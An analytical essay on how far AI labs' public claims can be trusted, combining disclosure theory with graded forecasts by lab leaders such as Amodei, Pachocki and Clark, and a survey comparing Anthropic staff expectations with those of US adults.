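A lab with a weak model would overstate the model's capabilities to investors in private, so investors can't trust what a lab tells them privately. Regulators have the same problem, because a lab with a strong model would understate the model's capabilities to them. Both kinds of lab do better to tell the truth in public, because a public lie reaches both audiences, and the lab would lose more with one than it gained by fooling the other.

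Now suppose the lab is about to sell shares and investors matter twice as much. The figures in their column become +6 and −4. A lab with a strong model still tells the truth, but the total for a weak one is now −1, so the lab calls the weak model strong as well and its public statement carries no information. Conflicting incentives keep a lab honest only while they are roughly in balance, and that balance can shift with the company's finances. Anthropic was preparing to go public when it published its figures on AI-written code. The figures may still be right, but the timing is a reason to rely more on the parts that outsiders can check.

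A second audience can also prevent honest communication with the first. Farrell and Gibbons describe a company that could speak truthfully to the capital market in private, but also wants to scare off a potential rival. If deterring the rival matters more to the company, investors learn nothing from its public statements. A lab might likewise tell its backers frankly about a disappointing training run while sounding confident in public.

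All this assumes that investors and officials hear the same forecast. A lab can escape the constraints of speaking publicly by separately promising investors enormous advances and assuring officials that such advances are remote. Comparing what it says in share documents, testimony and recruitment talks is therefore a useful check, which outsiders can partly do themselves.

Sometimes a speaker who could tell the truth prefers not to. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss with two candidates for a promotion, each of whom will stay as long as they have a fair chance of getting it. Naming the winner would drive the other away, so the boss says nothing. Labs have comparable reasons to be vague about which product or research programme they expect to win. Jiang also cites Gigler's (1994) theory that managers who want to sound optimistic to investors and pessimistic to competitors give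 a range, which gets wider the more those two aims conflict.

### When silence is bad news

*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a hypothetical company offering its shares to the public. Its officers present audited accounts, an earnings forecast and an impressive demonstration of new technology. An investor can verify the accounts immediately but has to wait to see whether the forecast comes true. Much of a lab's private evidence is more like the accounts, because a loss curve or a test result already exists and the lab could let someone inspect it.

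*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and a paper by Milgrom from the same year founded the theory of such cases. Grossman and Milgrom assumed that people can withhold evidence but can't fake it. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates the theory with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students with at least 3.8 reveal their grades, employers will assume that a silent student has the average of the rest, 2.9. Everyone above 2.9 then does better by revealing their grades. That lowers the average of those still silent to 2.45, so more students reveal their grades, and this continues until only those with the lowest grades have nothing to gain by doing so. Employers should therefore assume that a silent student has the lowest possible average.

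By this logic, a lab that publishes its new model's scores on nine well-known benchmarks and leaves out the tenth probably did badly on the tenth. The argument holds only if everyone knows that the lab has the result and the lab can publish it without expense or other drawbacks. For labs, one or both of these conditions often fail.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, wanted to explain why managers keep quiet even about things that couldn't help a rival, such as their own earnings forecasts. His answer was that a silent manager may have nothing to report. Suppose that there is a 50% chance that a lab has run a certain test, that results are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that a lab without a result can't prove that it has none. If *y* is the lowest result that a lab would publish, the condition Jiang gives for it becomes

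0.5 × (0.5 − *y*) = 0.5 × *y*²/2

and the solution is *y* ≈ 0.41. Out of 100 labs, 50 have no result, about 21 have one below 0.41 and hide it, and about 29 publish. Outsiders who see a silent lab should expect a result of about 0.41 on average. That is lower than the 0.50 they would expect from a lab they knew nothing about, but far better than a lab with a terrible result deserves.

If outsiders were 90% sure that the lab had run the test, the cut-off would drop to 0.24. A lab would therefore find it harder to hide bad results if outsiders knew which tests it had run, even if they didn't know the results. Everyone knows that a lab tracks its training loss, so if it doesn't report the loss, outsiders can tell that it is withholding a result. They are much less sure whether a lab has measured how far a model would help a novice with a biological weapon, or how much AI speeds up its own researchers.

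The theory treats whether a lab has a result as a matter of luck, but in practice the lab decides which tests to run. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, Ezell and Bucknall use the history of tobacco, drug and chemical companies to classify ways of managing awkward evidence. Companies can influence what research gets done and how, control who sees the results, shape how much people trust those results, and avoid acknowledging the risk. A lab that never runs a test can truthfully say that it has no evidence of danger. One remedy that Ezell and Bucknall consider is making some experiments compulsory. Their argument rests on incentives and on what other industries did, so it identifies where to look but doesn't establish that a given lab behaves this way.

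The other reason to withhold evidence is the cost of publishing it. In Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), publishing evidence costs the firm an amount *c*, for example because it helps competitors. If results are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, the firm publishes only those above 2*c*. When *c* is 0.2, it withholds results below 0.4, and when *c* is 0.5 or more, it publishes nothing. Labs do bear such costs. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that their disclosures about loss and compute in late 2026 helped competitors, and Anthropic has cited confidentiality when removing passages from its risk reports. Outsiders usually have to rely on the lab's own account of how large the cost is.

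Smith adds that whether a firm publishes good news depends on how rivals would respond. News that the firm has pulled ahead may discourage them, in which case the firm is glad to publish it. Good news about the whole industry encourages them, so the firm keeps it quiet. A high benchmark score is largely the first kind of news, while the discovery that a new training method works is closer to the second. This fits OpenAI's choice in 2023 to publish GPT-4's scores but withhold its size and training compute.

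A lab may stay silent even when its results are very good. Smith cites Wagenhofer (1990), who found that firms may disclose only moderate values when someone might harm them for looking too successful. A lab that says nothing about an unreleased model may be hiding a disappointing model or one strong enough to attract regulators' attention.

People also tend to be too trusting when others withhold information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. Players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many recipients were not suspicious enough unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of system cards rarely get such feedback, because they seldom find out what a lab left out.

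### Reasons to believe the labs

Smith notes that managers often publish bad news, and that Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020) found they do so more often than the standard theory of voluntary disclosure can explain. That theory assumes that managers care only about the current share price. Managers who also care about their reputation, or about being sued for withholding information from investors, have reasons to be open. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) applies a similar argument to frontier AI, proposing that better documentation of how labs manage risk could lower their costs as well as make development safer.

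The same arithmetic as before can include reputation. Suppose listeners think a lab is equally likely to be careful, saying "soon" in 10% of the cases where that is false, or eager, saying it in 60% of them. The lab's first "soon" raises their estimate of the chance that the capability will arrive soon from 20% to 39%. If the deadline passes without the capability arriving, their estimate of the chance that the lab is eager rises from 50% to 86%, and its next "soon" on a similar question will raise a 20% estimate only to 30%. A lab that expects to need its listeners' trust again therefore has a reason to avoid false alarms.

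If the forecast had come true, listeners would have learned nothing about which kind of lab made it, because both kinds say "soon" equally often when that is true. To tell them apart, listeners need to know what a lab says when progress is about to be disappointing.

Damage to a lab's reputation deters exaggerated forecasts only if it would come while the person making the forecast still cares. Reputation therefore restrains short-term forecasts more than long-term ones. A lab that oversells a model due in three months will soon face customers who have tried it. A lab that exaggerates what its models will do by 2030 may have raised several rounds of funding by then, and its chief executive may have left.

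The risk of leaks makes it hard for a lab to publish a forecast that contradicts what it privately believes. Hundreds of employees may see the training results that the forecast is supposedly based on, and many of them later move to competitors. A chief executive who publicly predicted fast progress while privately expecting slow progress would need all of them to keep quiet. Leaks are a weaker safeguard against exaggeration, because when the evidence is ambiguous, a lab can exaggerate its forecast by a year or two and leave employees little to expose.

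Competition discourages labs from hiding progress. If rivals are only a few months behind, a lab that holds back a strong model to seem less advanced gives up sales and may lose its lead. A lab is therefore unlikely to be concealing a model years ahead of anything on sale. But competition does little to stop a lab from hiding a lead of two or three months, or from citing models that nobody outside can test to claim a lead it doesn't have.

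### Costly acts

An action can be more convincing than a statement if taking it would be a mistake for someone who didn't mean what they said. In the standard example, which the MIT lecturer also uses, an employer can infer from a degree that a job applicant is able if studying is harder for less able people. If the degree were equally hard for everyone, the employer couldn't infer ability from it, however hard it was.

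Long contracts for computing power are the closest labs come to betting on their forecasts. Suppose a lab agrees to pay $50 billion for chips over five years, and the chips will earn $80 billion if its forecast comes true and nothing if it doesn't. Signing makes sense only if the lab thinks the forecast has more than a 62.5% chance of coming true, so the contract would be strong evidence of what its managers believe.

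But chips are useful even if progress disappoints. If the lab could still earn $40 billion by renting them out or serving ordinary customers, it should sign at any probability above 25%. The contract's terms matter as much as its headline value, including whether the lab can cancel, resell the capacity or delay payment. If a failed lab would go bankrupt and leave lenders with most of the loss, its managers might sign with even less confidence.

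Such a contract is also a bet on revenue, which can grow even if AI never gains the ability that the lab has forecast. A company might need every chip to serve a popular coding assistant and have no firm opinion about whether AI will replace its researchers by 2028. It might also sign mainly to keep the chips from a competitor, or because investors see a large contract as evidence of confidence.

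Acts that slow a lab down deserve the same scrutiny. Anthropic's decision to delay its next pre-training run is better evidence of concern about safety than a speech would be, because it risks some of the company's lead. How much of the lead is at risk depends on how Anthropic uses its staff and chips during the delay, and a reputation for caution helps the company with regulators and recruits. Disclosures that help rivals can also have a hidden benefit for the lab, as when Kaplan's disclosure about training compute made Anthropic look unusually efficient.

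Even the best of these acts can show only that a lab's leaders believe what they say. They may still be mistaken, because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join a lab, and once there, they spend their days with colleagues who expect it too.

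## How have lab leaders' public forecasts turned out?

Lab leaders make most of their forecasts in interviews, livestreams and policy papers, and they rarely specify what would count as a forecast coming true. Anyone grading the forecasts later has to interpret the wording, so two fair-minded people can reach different verdicts. Most of the boldest forecasts concern 2027 or later, so they can't be graded yet.

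The table covers twelve forecasts as they stood on December 5, 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the two forecasts about code in a public interview, and their wording comes from the transcript, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). The two research goals come from a livestream by OpenAI (2025), and the last entry comes from an interview in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The others come from jessicata's yearly collection of AI predictions on the forum LessWrong.

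| Speaker and date | Wording | Kind of statement | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI, 2024 | AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | Forecast without a test | End of 2025 | Missed; without a test, nobody can say how late it is |
| Elon Musk, xAI, 2025 | Digital superintelligence this year or "next year for sure" | Forecast at 100% | End of 2026 | Open |
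| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta, 2025 | In 12 to 18 months AI will write "most of the code that's going toward these efforts" (AI work inside Meta) | Forecast ("I would guess") | 2026 | Ungraded; the answer lies in Meta's records |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | AI writing "90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" | Forecast | September 2025 | Missed; about four months to a year late at Anthropic, unknown for the industry |
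| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | In twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code" | A "may" | March 2026 | Had not happened, but "may" can't be wrong |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Forecast in one version, a "could" in another | Mid-2027 on a generous reading | Open |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI will be "capable of making very small discoveries" in 2026 | Forecast | End of 2026 | Came true, and proved too cautious |
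| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI, October 2025 | "quite capable AI research interns" | Company goal | September 2026 | Met on time by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI, October 2025 | "a meaningful, fully automated AI researcher" | Company goal | March 2028 | Open |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind, 2025 | "a 50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years" | Probability for an undefined event | 2028 | Open |
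| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, 2025 | AI that invents its own scientific hypotheses is "probably like 3-5 years away" | Forecast | 2028 to 2030 | Open |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic, May 2026 | "more likely than not" that an AI can build a better version of itself unaided | Forecast; Axios gives 60% or more | End of 2028 | Open |

Musk has pushed back his date for an AI that is smarter than any human at anything as the date approached. In 2024 he predicted it for 2025, and in 2025 he predicted it for that year or, "for sure", 2026. "For sure" means a probability of 1, so if 2026 ends without such an AI, the forecast gets a Brier score of 1.

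Legg gave a probability and a date, but people don't agree on what AGI is. The same problem affects the prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AGI will "probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. Hassabis was more specific about what the AI would have to do. It would have to come up with something like a new Riemann hypothesis, so proving an existing conjecture would not count. That gives mathematicians a shared test, though they could still disagree about whether a given conjecture was good enough.

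### Ninety percent of the code

On March 10, 2025, Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asked Amodei how AI would affect jobs. Amodei replied that programming was one of the areas where AI was advancing fastest, and gave the two forecasts in the table. He said programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, how it should work with other code and whether the design was secure, and that AI would make them more productive while they did. Eventually, he said, AI would take over those tasks too, which he called "little islands".

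Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. He could have meant all professional programming or only Anthropic's. The count could include every script that someone runs once and deletes, or only the lines that programmers merge into a shared codebase. One reader of jessicata's collection thought lines were the natural unit, but guessed from the question about jobs that Amodei meant something like 90% of economically useful code.

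The forecast failed for the industry as a whole. Six months after it was made, the news site The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade it, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence for exact figures, but the true share would have to be more than twice the higher estimate for the forecast to be correct. A year after the forecast, a technology blogger who had saved the quotation expecting to laugh at it judged it more favorably. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) said that Amodei was not "exactly right", but that his only error was putting things too simply.

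Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assessed the forecast only as it applied to Anthropic in October 2025, just over seven months after the interview. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, he estimated that AI wrote roughly half of the lines of code Anthropic merged, and that a minority of teams had reached 90%. If every useful line counted, including one-off scripts, AI's share across the company would have been closer to 90% than to 50%. Greenblatt drew partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff, so readers can't check these estimates.

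Amodei described the result differently. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. He later told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly". Several news outlets reported only the first answer. This bothered Greenblatt more than the missed date. Greenblatt concluded that outsiders shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff figures, especially when they benefit him, but trusted precise statements in system cards more, because more people at a lab check those.

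Anthropic has not given a date for reaching 90%, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose Claude's share of merged code was 50% in October 2025 and 80%, the minimum Anthropic reported, in May 2026. The odds that Claude had written a given line then rose from 1:1 to 4:1 in seven months, doubling every three and a half months. At that pace, they would reach 9:1, or 90%, around September 2026, a year after the deadline.

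The volume of code suggests an earlier date. Kwa (2026) gives Anthropic's code output per person as 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. If people typed no more code by hand than before, hand-written code made up at most 40%, 17% and 12.5% of the total in those quarters. They probably typed much less. Nolan (2026) reported in January, in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, had not written any code for more than two months. If Anthropic's staff had cut their own typing by just under half, Claude's share would have passed 90% in the first quarter, four to six months late. However, Anthropic had a strong incentive to publish the highest figure it could defend, and its figure for May was only "more than 80%", which makes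 a later date more likely.

So Amodei was right about the direction but wrong about the date. Greenblatt took "three to six months" to imply a probability of about 65% that it would happen within six. That would give Amodei a Brier score of about 0.42, worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%. Greenblatt, who had doubted the forecast, estimated that a sceptic like him outscored Amodei by "a little over 1 bit". One bit means giving the actual outcome twice the probability, so such a sceptic would have put the chance of a miss at a little over 70%, against Amodei's implied 35%.

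Lines of code are a poor measure of useful output, so the forecast would have meant less than it seemed to even if it had come true on time. In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI sped up their work by only 20% to 40%, although it probably wrote most of the code they merged.

In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said the technology had advanced about as he had expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of a year or two is modest in a ten-year forecast, but it is several times the length of a three-to-six-month forecast.

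### OpenAI's research intern

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI's leaders described what Pachocki called their "internal goals and goal timelines". By September 2026 they wanted AI research interns that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a lot of computing power, and by March 2028 a fully automated AI researcher that could carry out larger research projects on its own. Pachocki warned that they might be "quite wrong" about the dates. Altman called both dates "plausible" and added, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before." These are goals and only weak forecasts, since calling a date "plausible" says very little about how likely it is.

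OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on September 6 that the company had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". Fortune (2026) also attributed the result to OpenAI's "own metrics". The same OpenAI announcement defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition concerns what the system can do, whereas in 2025 Pachocki had spoken of accelerating researchers, which concerns people's output.

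OpenAI published a good deal of supporting evidence. In mid-August, its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, or about 25 hours of AI agent time for every eight hours a person worked. Experiments per active researcher reached a record that month, and fewer people were asking colleagues for technical help. According to an AI classifier, agents' success rates generally rose between January and July on both easy and hard tasks.

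None of these figures measures how much faster the research went. An agent can run all day without producing anything useful, and OpenAI acknowledged that its researchers also had far more computing power than in 2025. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. That is consistent with a supervised intern's work, but it raises doubts about how often agents can complete tasks that take several days. OpenAI probably met the goal as most people would have understood it, but an outsider would need to choose a sample of multi-day tasks and watch agents attempt them to be sure.

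There is still time to set a test for the 2028 goal. OpenAI reports "strong progress" towards an automated researcher, but the goal it stated in 2025 was a "fully automated" one. The September announcement omits "fully" and describes a system that works under human supervision. A system that runs a month-long project after a person has approved the plan could meet the newer description but not the older one.

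### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. Its blog post about them gave the forecast in the table and attributed it to Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay is much more cautious, saying that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026" but could also take much longer. The recommendations were also weaker than the blog post, saying that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but elsewhere they stated flatly that someone would build the technology during the current administration, which means by January 2029.

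Amodei discussed much the same capability at the Council on Foreign Relations that month, saying he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields would arrive in two, three or perhaps four years. If that estimate covers the whole period up to 2029, his probability for early 2027 must be lower, though he didn't say by how much.

Greenblatt set out to make the forecast testable in November 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%. Amodei's essay describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to do anything a person can do through a computer, and capable of working alone on tasks that last days or weeks. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human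 speed. From this Greenblatt inferred three abilities:

- It could do all or virtually all AI research and development, at least as fast as people do it.
- Given enough background, it could take over the remote scientific work at almost any one company or laboratory in most relevant fields.
- It could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, although there might not be enough chips to do all of them at once.

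Greenblatt would count the forecast as clearly false if AI obviously had none of these abilities by the start of July 2027. He read "early 2027" as the first third of the year and added two months to be charitable. A system that Anthropic kept private would count, so outsiders might not learn the result until later. He put the forecast's probability of coming true at about 6%.

The main reason was METR's trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete half of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In late 2025, that trend pointed to tasks of about 16 hours by the end of 2026. Greenblatt expected AI to do worse on the messier work inside a lab, and thought beating the best engineers at the hardest tasks would take longer than matching decent ones. He estimated that even making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%.

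Greenblatt worked out what should happen before March 2027 if Anthropic was right, so he could check its forecast early. He started from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress. In October 2025, AI was about where the scenario had placed it in June, and the scenario took another 27 months from that point to reach powerful AI. Anthropic's forecast left 17 months, so each stage had to take about 60% as long as in the scenario. Greenblatt uses "a speed-up of two" to mean that AI is worth as much to the company as having all its research engineers work twice as fast, including in meetings and design.

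The evidence since then includes Greenblatt's estimates for the start of April 2026, in *My picture of the present in AI*, and Kwa's disputed estimate for the second quarter, which covers researchers at Anthropic. OpenAI's announcement is the most detailed public source for the autumn, but it describes a different company from the one that made the forecast.

| Date | What the forecast implied | What is known |
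|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers 1.8 times as fast; AI usually completes a day's task | Slightly behind: about 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic, and AI matching an engineer on tasks of about five hours |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; AI completes most two-week tasks | Behind: Kwa puts researchers' output at about 2.5 times, on a more generous measure |
| September 2026 | 5 times as fast; AI completes most tasks that take many months | Well behind on tasks: OpenAI reports well-defined tasks of up to a few days, under human direction |
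| October or November 2026 | AI usually completes massive software projects that are easy to check | Largely ahead: AI could often do this by April |
| December 2026 | AI does all or virtually all research engineering | Far off in September, when agents still needed a lot of human steering; the month is not over |

The June figure looks closer than it was, because Kwa and Greenblatt measure different things. For the first quarter of 2026, when code output per person was 5.8 times the old level, Kwa's simplest formula gives a 2.4-times increase in a researcher's output, while Greenblatt's estimates run from 1.4 to 1.6. If the gap between the two methods stayed the same, the second quarter would come to about 1.8 on Greenblatt's measure. That was the milestone for March, so progress in June would have been about three months behind the path to powerful AI. The later milestones are closer and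 closer together, so progress has probably fallen further behind since.

Greenblatt was wrong in the other direction. He had expected a speed-up of only 1.75 times by the end of 2026, and by this rough conversion Anthropic got there around the middle of the year. AI also became able to do long tasks with easily checked results much sooner than either path implied. In April, Greenblatt wrote that it could often do such tasks even when they would take the best human experts many months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) reports that he had expected progress in 2026 to be a little slower than in 2025, but came to expect it to be a good deal faster.

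He had said beforehand that after such a mixed result, with progress beating his expectations but falling short of the path to powerful AI, he would expect powerful AI sooner than before, and Anthropic should probably expect it later.

The forecast itself runs until July 2027. Given Greenblatt's odds and the even odds he attributed to Anthropic, a miss would be evidence for his forecast over Anthropic's by slightly less than two to one. The arrival of powerful AI in time would be evidence for Anthropic's by more than eight to one.

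### A model that trains its successor

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Axios it was "more likely than not" that, by the end of 2028, someone could tell an AI system to make a better version of itself and it would do so "completely autonomously". Axios reported this as a chance of at least 60% that a model will fully train its successor. A forecast of exactly 60% would get a Brier score of 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

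Anyone grading Clark's forecast will have to decide how much better the new version must be. A system that slightly adjusted its own training and gained a point on a benchmark would fit the forecast's wording, though that is hardly what Clark had in mind. Graders will also need to know whether people at the lab helped build the new version. Axios noted that the forecast accompanied the research agenda of the Anthropic Institute, which Clark heads, and called the agenda "a positioning play" as well as a real admission.

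Clark's figure is hard to reconcile with the forecast of powerful AI by early 2027, which he still supported in September 2025. Powerful AI, as Greenblatt defines it, can do virtually all AI research, including training a successor. Someone who gave that a 50% chance by mid-2027 and a 60% chance by the end of 2028 would be giving only a 10% chance that it first becomes possible in the eighteen months in between. That would be strange, since few people expect progress to stop in mid-2027. Either Clark's real figure for 2028 is well above 60%, or by May 2026 he gave powerful AI by early 2027 much less than a 50% chance. Outsiders wouldn't have to guess if labs restated their old forecasts each year with a current probability.

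### Forecasts that were too cautious

The clearest example from a lab is OpenAI's expectation that AI would make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. In 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI had been more confident in the 2028 date, which turned out to be more than a year too late.

Outsiders have made the same kind of mistake. On January 14, 2026, a forecaster who later joined METR published predictions for the year. A month later, the forecaster wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the predictions about software engineering already felt "much too conservative". In jessicata's collection, the author had expected AI to fail in 2025 at a small word puzzle that people find easy, or at a similar task, but the new reasoning models proved that wrong too.

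Cautious forecasts are harder to find than bold ones, partly because people rarely quote them. When a chief executive says that AI will replace half of all office workers next year, the press reports the forecast and later reports that it was wrong. Few people remember a researcher's forecast that next year's models will be somewhat better at algebra, even if the models improve far more than that.

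### Famous misses and complete records

This uneven memory can make a good forecaster look terrible. Suppose a lab leader makes 100 forecasts at 70% and 70 of them come true, which is perfect calibration. A critic and the lab's publicists each list the forecasts they remember, and every entry is accurate. The critic remembers half of the 30 misses and a tenth of the 70 hits, which makes 15 misses and 7 hits, so the leader seems to be right 32% of the time. The publicists remember half of the hits and a tenth of the misses, which makes 35 hits and 3 misses, so the leader seems to be right 92% of the time.

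The choice of deadline also distorts scorecards. A forecast that something will happen by 2030 can come true in 2026, but it can't fail until 2030 is over, so anyone who grades long-range forecasts early will find mostly hits. Forecasts for the coming year can fail quickly, and people who publish striking ones tend to be those who expect the fastest progress. For 2025, jessicata graded eleven predictions by lab leaders and others. One was correct, one was partly correct and nine were wrong or probably wrong, eight of them because they expected too much of AI. jessicata describes the collection as a convenience sample and warns about this selection effect. The twelve forecasts in the first table are also a selection, so their hit rate would mean very little.

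Scoring public forecasts can also penalise the labs that make them, because a lab that never gives dates cannot be marked wrong. When Greenblatt examined Anthropic's forecast, he knew of no other AI company with an official date for AGI. He worried that his criticism might lead companies to say less, so he praised Amodei for forecasting at all and asked for more forecasts about the next three to twelve months.

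The fairest way to assess forecasts is to choose which ones to include before looking at how they turned out. One reader of jessicata's post suggested a program that would gather every testable prediction from about a hundred prominent commentators and grade them automatically. It could also show whether each person usually erred by expecting too much or too little.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, already does something similar for its own predictions. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, each naming an event, a threshold and a deadline. The next edition grades all of them, with the original wording unchanged. Of the 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 failed. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial success counts as half. Both rates are far better than the one correct prediction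 in eleven from jessicata's collection, but selection may not explain the whole gap because the two sets covered different questions.

From the complete record, the authors can also see where they go wrong. For predictions up to 2024, they scored 75% on what companies would do and 63% on research, counting partial successes as half, but only 38% each on investment and geopolitics. Many of the predictions that missed came true later. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. They marked it as a miss in 2024, but it later came true, much as Amodei's 90% forecast did. The authors are right to count such cases as failures, because a government or investor acting on a forecast needs to know when something will happen as well as what will happen.

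The authors grade their own forecasts and advise readers to be suspicious of the partial successes, which made up half of their latest ten forecasts. They publish no probabilities, so their record can't show whether they are well calibrated. A hit rate of 48% would indicate excellent calibration if they had thought each event about as likely as not, but serious overconfidence if they had been 80% sure.

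## Do insiders forecast better than outsiders?

Investors and officials listen to chief executives' forecasts, so those forecasts may differ from what people inside the lab believe. Staff surveys come closer to those private beliefs. In August 2026 Anthropic asked 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions, and *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares their answers.

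### What staff expect

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Think AI could do four-fifths or more of their own job by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Share of their working time that AI could cover by 2030 (average answer) | 28% among workers | 75% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
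| US economic growth in 2030 that their answers imply (median) | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The averages and growth figures appear in a Korean summary of the full study by 박정환 (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*. The researchers calculated the growth figures by feeding each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model.

The polling company Morning Consult questioned the adults, who had signed up to take surveys online, and weighted their answers to match the US population. Anthropic polled its own staff in every department. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the adults answered "don't know", and the published percentages leave them out. Counting them as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. The public's view may also be shifting, since the figure was 44% when Morning Consult asked a new sample in September.

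The 91% is the share of staff who said yes, not the probability they assigned, so it makes the two groups look further apart than they may be. If people say yes when they think the chance is above 50%, and estimates within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, the staff's average estimate would be about 70% and the public's about 46%. The 52-point gap in the survey would then come from a 24-point gap in belief. Someone at the staff average would get a Brier score of 0.09 if the discovery came in time and 0.49 if it didn't, compared with 0.29 and 0.21 for someone at the public average. The question is open until the end of 2030, and people may still disagree then about what counts as "Nobel-level".

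According to IT之家's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026), relaying a Business Insider report, the median Anthropic employee expects AI to be able to do 95% of the work of developing a new model by the end of 2030. Anthropic stresses that these are employees' opinions, not company forecasts.

### Why staff expect more

Insiders and outsiders broadly agree about what AI can do today. The survey suggests that they disagree mostly about how it will develop, although insiders also report already saving much more time with it than outsiders do. The agreement about today's AI is surprising if you accept the account in *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), which describes a technology that underwhelms people in daily use while its trajectory frightens the people closest to it.

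Anthropic's staff might expect more progress than outsiders do because they have private evidence, use better tools every day, or own shares in the company, or because people who expect fast progress choose to work there. Each explanation implies different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Private evidence | Staff who see unreleased models and research results expect more than colleagues who don't, and forecast more accurately | The same employees before and after they get access |
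| Daily use of better tools | Heavy users elsewhere expect nearly as much as staff | Engineers at other companies with similar AI budgets |
| Self-selection | Recruits expect as much on their first day as they do a year later | New recruits, and people who turned down an offer |
| Financial stake | Expectations rise with the value of a person's shares | Staff with large and small holdings, and those who have sold |

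It would also be useful to survey former staff, who have the same temperament as before but no longer have access to private information. If their expectations moved back towards the public's within a year or two of leaving, self-selection could not fully explain why insiders' expectations differ. But some people leave because they disagree with their colleagues, and many keep their shares, so a survey would have to ask why they left and whether they still own shares. Anthropic could use the answers it already has to compare researchers with staff in departments such as sales.

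Private evidence about unreleased models doesn't explain the gap well. If staff were thinking of those models, they should have rated today's AI more highly than the public did, unless they took the question to be about released products. A lead of two or three months also matters little for forecasts about 2030. Private evidence about the speed of research could matter more, because faster research brings every later milestone forward.

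There is more evidence for daily use as a source of insider advantage. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. It also tracks the same employees over time and finds that their output rose as they adopted new tools. Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, estimates that the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in its use of AI.

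Heavy users outside the lab also think AI can do a lot of their work. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* covers a survey of roughly 9,700 users of Anthropic's Claude. About 14% said AI could already do 60% to 90% of their tasks, and another 4% said it could do their entire job. Among US workers overall, only 5% expect AI to be able to do 80% of their work even by 2030. Occupation accounts for part of this difference, because more of the general public does manual or service work. IT之家 reports that people in repair, production and transport expected AI to take on the least, while workers in technology, business and finance expected more. But occupation explains much less about what people expect of AI in science, so it can't easily account for the gap over Nobel-level discoveries.

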